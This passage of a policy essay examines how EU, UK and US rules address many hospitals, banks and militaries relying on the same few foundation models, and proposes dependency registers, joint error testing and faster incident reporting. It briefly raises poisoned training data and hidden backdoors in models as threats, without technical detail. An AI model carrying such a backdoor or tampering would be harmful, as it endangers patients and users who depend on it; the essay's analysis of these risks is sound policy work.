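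The EU AI Office may also have too few officials. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Amendments in July 2026 gave the Office more work by making it the sole supervisor of AI products that companies build on their own models.

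The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of Maven would be exempt. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies should still owe the duties for the model itself, and an army may benefit from the resulting testing and security. But the Act does not require anyone to check whether the army's targeting software and its headquarters' assistants would make the same mistake.

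### One product at a time

The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses apply more directly to the work that matters in an emergency. They cover software that sorts emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or decides which patients are most urgent, as well as AI in many medical devices. Developers will have to test these systems' accuracy, guard against poisoned data, and design the systems so that staff can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to trust their output too much. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust.

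None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, shortly before most were due to start. Technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

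Triage and dispatch systems on the market by December 2027 are exempt until someone substantially modifies them, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys triage software in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without these protections.

Medical-device approval already applies to diagnostic software, and starts from what the manufacturer says the product is for. In the United States, manufacturers of most moderate-risk devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. New kinds of device, and those that patients' lives depend on, generally need more evidence. For diagnostic software, much of the evidence is usually its accuracy on past cases. Reviewers judge each product on its own.

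Many uses of foundation models escape regulatory review. A general chatbot is not a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors use it that way. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study casts doubt on this safeguard, because doctors deferred to wrong answers more often when citations seemed to support them.

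Officials can review and approve every product and still miss the risk that many will fail together. Suppose ten companies build software for reading chest scans on the same foundation model, and each product misses 5% of tumours. On 1,000 scans with tumours, any two of the products would both miss two or three if their errors were independent, but 50 if the shared model caused all the errors. Reviewers would see a 5% miss rate for each product in both cases, and if each manufacturer had used its own scans, they could not check whether the products missed the same tumours.

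The same difficulty continues after approval. If the flaw leads to two complaints a month about each of the ten products, an official who sorts complaints by brand will see ten small problems rather than 20 complaints about one fault, unless the official knows which model each product uses.

The FDA lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, which can speed up repairs. But a manufacturer that rents its foundation model can't fully control the plan, because the provider may change or retire the model.

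### Shared suppliers in finance

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors combined data from these registers to find the suppliers the sector depends on most (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

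In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the criteria included how much damage a supplier's failure could do, how important its customers are and how concentrated their reliance is. Financial firms remain fully responsible for their own resilience even when supervisors oversee their supplier, PwC Legal notes, so a bank can't treat a designation as a guarantee.

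The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four suppliers designated are cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England and two other regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, because a failure at one could affect many firms or markets at once, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains.

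Under the financial regimes, supervisors first consider who would lose service together, which the AI Act largely leaves out, so these regimes are most useful against outages. In these first rounds, neither the EU nor the UK designated a company that mainly sells foundation models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can examine how reliably a designated cloud company hosts a model, but that gives them little say over how another company trained it.

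It is too early to tell whether this oversight makes outages rarer. It does not prevent all of them. Microsoft's email service failed for more than 18 hours in November 2026, four months after British regulators began overseeing the company.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, examines whether financial rules are adequate. It compares features of AI with five sources of financial crises, such as many firms sharing one exposure or a critical service having no substitute. It concludes that concentration and model uniformity can each worsen four of the five. This conclusion is expert judgement, and the report does not estimate the size of the effects.

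Cecchetti and colleagues identify a danger in uniformity that traditional stress tests do not capture well. Those tests trace which banks would lose money if another bank failed, but a flawed model or a corrupt data update could make many banks fail at once even if none of them owed the others anything. The problem is older than AI, since four suppliers of risk-management software already have more than half the market. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that concentration could expose a firm to high costs if it had to replace an AI provider that got into trouble.

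The committee considers existing financial rules probably sufficient if regulators adjust them, for instance by changing how much capital banks must hold and making more use of automatic trading pauses. But it also says that concentration among AI providers and model uniformity may require fundamental changes. The AI Act focuses on risks to individuals, and DORA does not address the systemic risks that technology suppliers create. Most AI providers are based outside the EU, which makes them harder to regulate.

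The committee also wants supervisors to build their own AI systems where possible instead of relying on commercial ones. The Cambridge survey found that many financial regulators use the same company's models as the firms they supervise, and building their own systems could help with this problem.

Some of these remedies would not work in medicine. Capital reserves can absorb a bank's losses from a shared error, but they can't undo a patient's death. Hospitals also have no close equivalent of DORA. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires many of them to manage risks from their suppliers and report significant incidents, but it does not set up a way for regulators to designate and directly oversee the model companies that hospitals share.

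### American procurement rules and bills

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so much of the US government's influence over them comes from its purchases. The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. Their contracts should let them move data and models elsewhere and provide for transferring the knowledge a new supplier would need. These terms help an agency that has months to switch, but do not ensure that a second model is ready if the agency must switch immediately. The guidance also excludes national security systems, such as the classified networks where the Pentagon relied on Claude.

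More recent Pentagon guidance instead requires the language models the department buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to document their models, provide a way to report bad outputs, and respond to written notice of an apparent violation within 15 business days. Reports from different units could help the Pentagon spot a shared error if someone compared them, but three weeks is far too long to wait for a supplier's response during a military operation.

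In June 2026, an executive order also directed officials to create a voluntary framework for the government and AI companies to evaluate frontier models, according to Harris and Cho. These evaluations could find a dangerous flaw before release. But companies can opt out, and testing a model does not show how many hospitals depend on it.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering them. Suppliers would also have to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue was material. The rules would generally apply to companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent,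 2026).

The suppliers would also have to disclose who has access to their models' parameters and training. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their disclosures to the Pentagon were still accurate and complete. If the bill became law, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations.

The Banks and Gillibrand bill would do more about tampering than the other American procurement measures, and its reports would also cover suspected incidents that affect a model's availability. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when a company discovers an incident, and it may never discover a well-hidden backdoor. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so a hospital using the same model might not hear about the incident. Depending on the final wording, the $100 million threshold could also exclude a company whose model reaches the military inside another company's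 product, as Claude did through Palantir.

Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI more generally. As of 4 December 2026, none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

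The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. These evaluators might notice poisoned data sooner than outsiders would. Liability could give developers a financial reason to prevent some harms that would otherwise cost them little, though it is unclear whether a model's wrong diagnosis would count as its action if a doctor accepted it.

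All three proposals focus on the model, but a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still misdiagnose an unfamiliar poisoning as influenza in 200 hospitals.

### How rules can add to the risk

A regulator's power to withdraw a model is valuable if an attacker has altered the model. But a sudden withdrawal would cut off every hospital that depends on it. An export-control order had a similar effect in June 2026, when it led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer.

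Procurement officials can also cut agencies off from a supplier. After President Trump's order against Anthropic in February, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, removed the company from its AI platform and its government-wide contracts. Harris and Cho report that the agency restored the company after a court temporarily blocked the order in March. Agencies that bought through these channels lost a supplier because of a political and legal dispute, not a new fault in its models.

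Withdrawing a model can do harm even when it is faulty. Suppose hospital staff misjudge 10% of cases without AI, and a flaw raises the model's error rate from 5% to 7%. Withdrawing the model overnight would cause three more wrong decisions per 100 cases than keeping it. If the flaw affected only one disease, hospitals could stop using the model for patients who might have that disease and keep using it for everyone else.

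A regulator could also let critical users keep an older version for a fixed period if that version did not have the same fault. Such exceptions are risky after tampering because every extra day gives the attack more time to work. The regulator would need to know in advance which users had a working fallback.

Regulation can also leave buyers with fewer suppliers. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of that revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Orrick notes that the EU's 2026 amendments ease this burden by extending simpler documentation and lower penalty limits to more medium-sized companies. In the United States, Lyskawa (2026) warns that the Pentagon's broadly worded guidance on neutral AI could deter smaller contractors from competing.

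Common standards could also make the remaining models more alike. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request technical standards that satisfy both the AI Act and existing product laws, which should save companies work. But if every developer adjusts its model to pass the same tests, the models could all keep the weaknesses that those tests miss. Nobody appears to have measured whether regulation has this effect. Regulators could reduce the risk by changing the test cases often and letting companies choose how to achieve the required results. Common standards also help buyers who want a backup, because they make suppliers easier to compare.

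### What a rule on shared dependence would require

A rule for hospitals and emergency services could start with a register like the one DORA requires of financial firms. Each organisation would list the tasks it can't do without, the model and version it uses for each, the provider, where the model runs and what would take over if it failed. An authority that combined the lists might find that 45 of a region's 60 emergency departments use the same model under six brand names, which no hospital could have learned from its own list.

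The obvious objection to the register is the paperwork, and experience under DORA is only partly reassuring because banks have compliance departments that a small hospital lacks. To reduce the burden, lawmakers could limit the register to tasks whose failure would endanger lives within a day, and make software companies disclose which model each product contains. Security is a more serious objection, since an attacker could use a complete register to choose which model to target. The authority could keep the combined list on a protected system and publish only totals, but someone might still steal the list.

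The authority could use the register to choose which models to test together. It would give them the same confidential cases and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. If a doctor needed 15 minutes to establish the right answer to each case, 10,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The authority could reuse the cases for every product until they leaked.

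Tests of whether models make the same errors can't rule out very rare joint failures. They could also encourage the wrong behaviour if a low error correlation became a condition of approval, because a poor model can lower its correlation with better ones by making extra mistakes of its own. It would be safer to set a separate minimum for accuracy and publish the joint results for buyers.

Joint exercises would show whether fallbacks still work when everyone needs them at once. Suppose three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests. If the largest fails and its customers switch to the other two in proportion to their size, the load on each doubles. Paying companies to keep that much capacity idle would be very expensive.

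Giving critical users priority would cost far less. If 2% of the failed provider's requests came from such users, moving only those requests would raise the other providers' load by about 2%. Many customers would want to be classed as critical, so the authority would need a strict definition.

Hospital managers could reasonably object to disconnecting 60 emergency departments on the same afternoon. The authority could instead replay past requests to test the providers' capacity, and separately switch a few departments at a time to test the staff. This would be safer for patients, but it would probably make the region look better prepared than it is, because staff would never face a full-scale failure.

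Incident reports would need to name the underlying model, so that someone could connect faults in products sold under different brands. Warnings would have to reach other users as well as the government. Short outages and near misses should be reported too. The reporting deadline should depend on the danger. Seventy-two hours may be reasonable for a stolen model, but in the hypothetical outbreak described earlier, hospitals would assess another 360 patients with the new disease in that time.

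Companies could fairly object that early reports are often wrong, may help attackers and could be used against them in court. Sending a brief confidential alert first, and a fuller account once a repair is ready, would reduce these problems. But if hospitals received several alerts a week, staff might start ignoring them. Nurses at Michigan had a similar problem with sepsis alerts, which they found too numerous to manage.

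Armed forces would need a separate, secret version of these arrangements. A defence ministry could order its own units to keep a register and hold exercises without waiting for a new law. It would be harder to decide what the military and civilian authorities should tell each other. If hospitals discovered a fault in a model that also ran on a classified network, the military would need to know quickly. But if the military found the fault first, it might want to keep it secret because an enemy used the same model, leaving hospitals to use a model that their government knew was unsafe.
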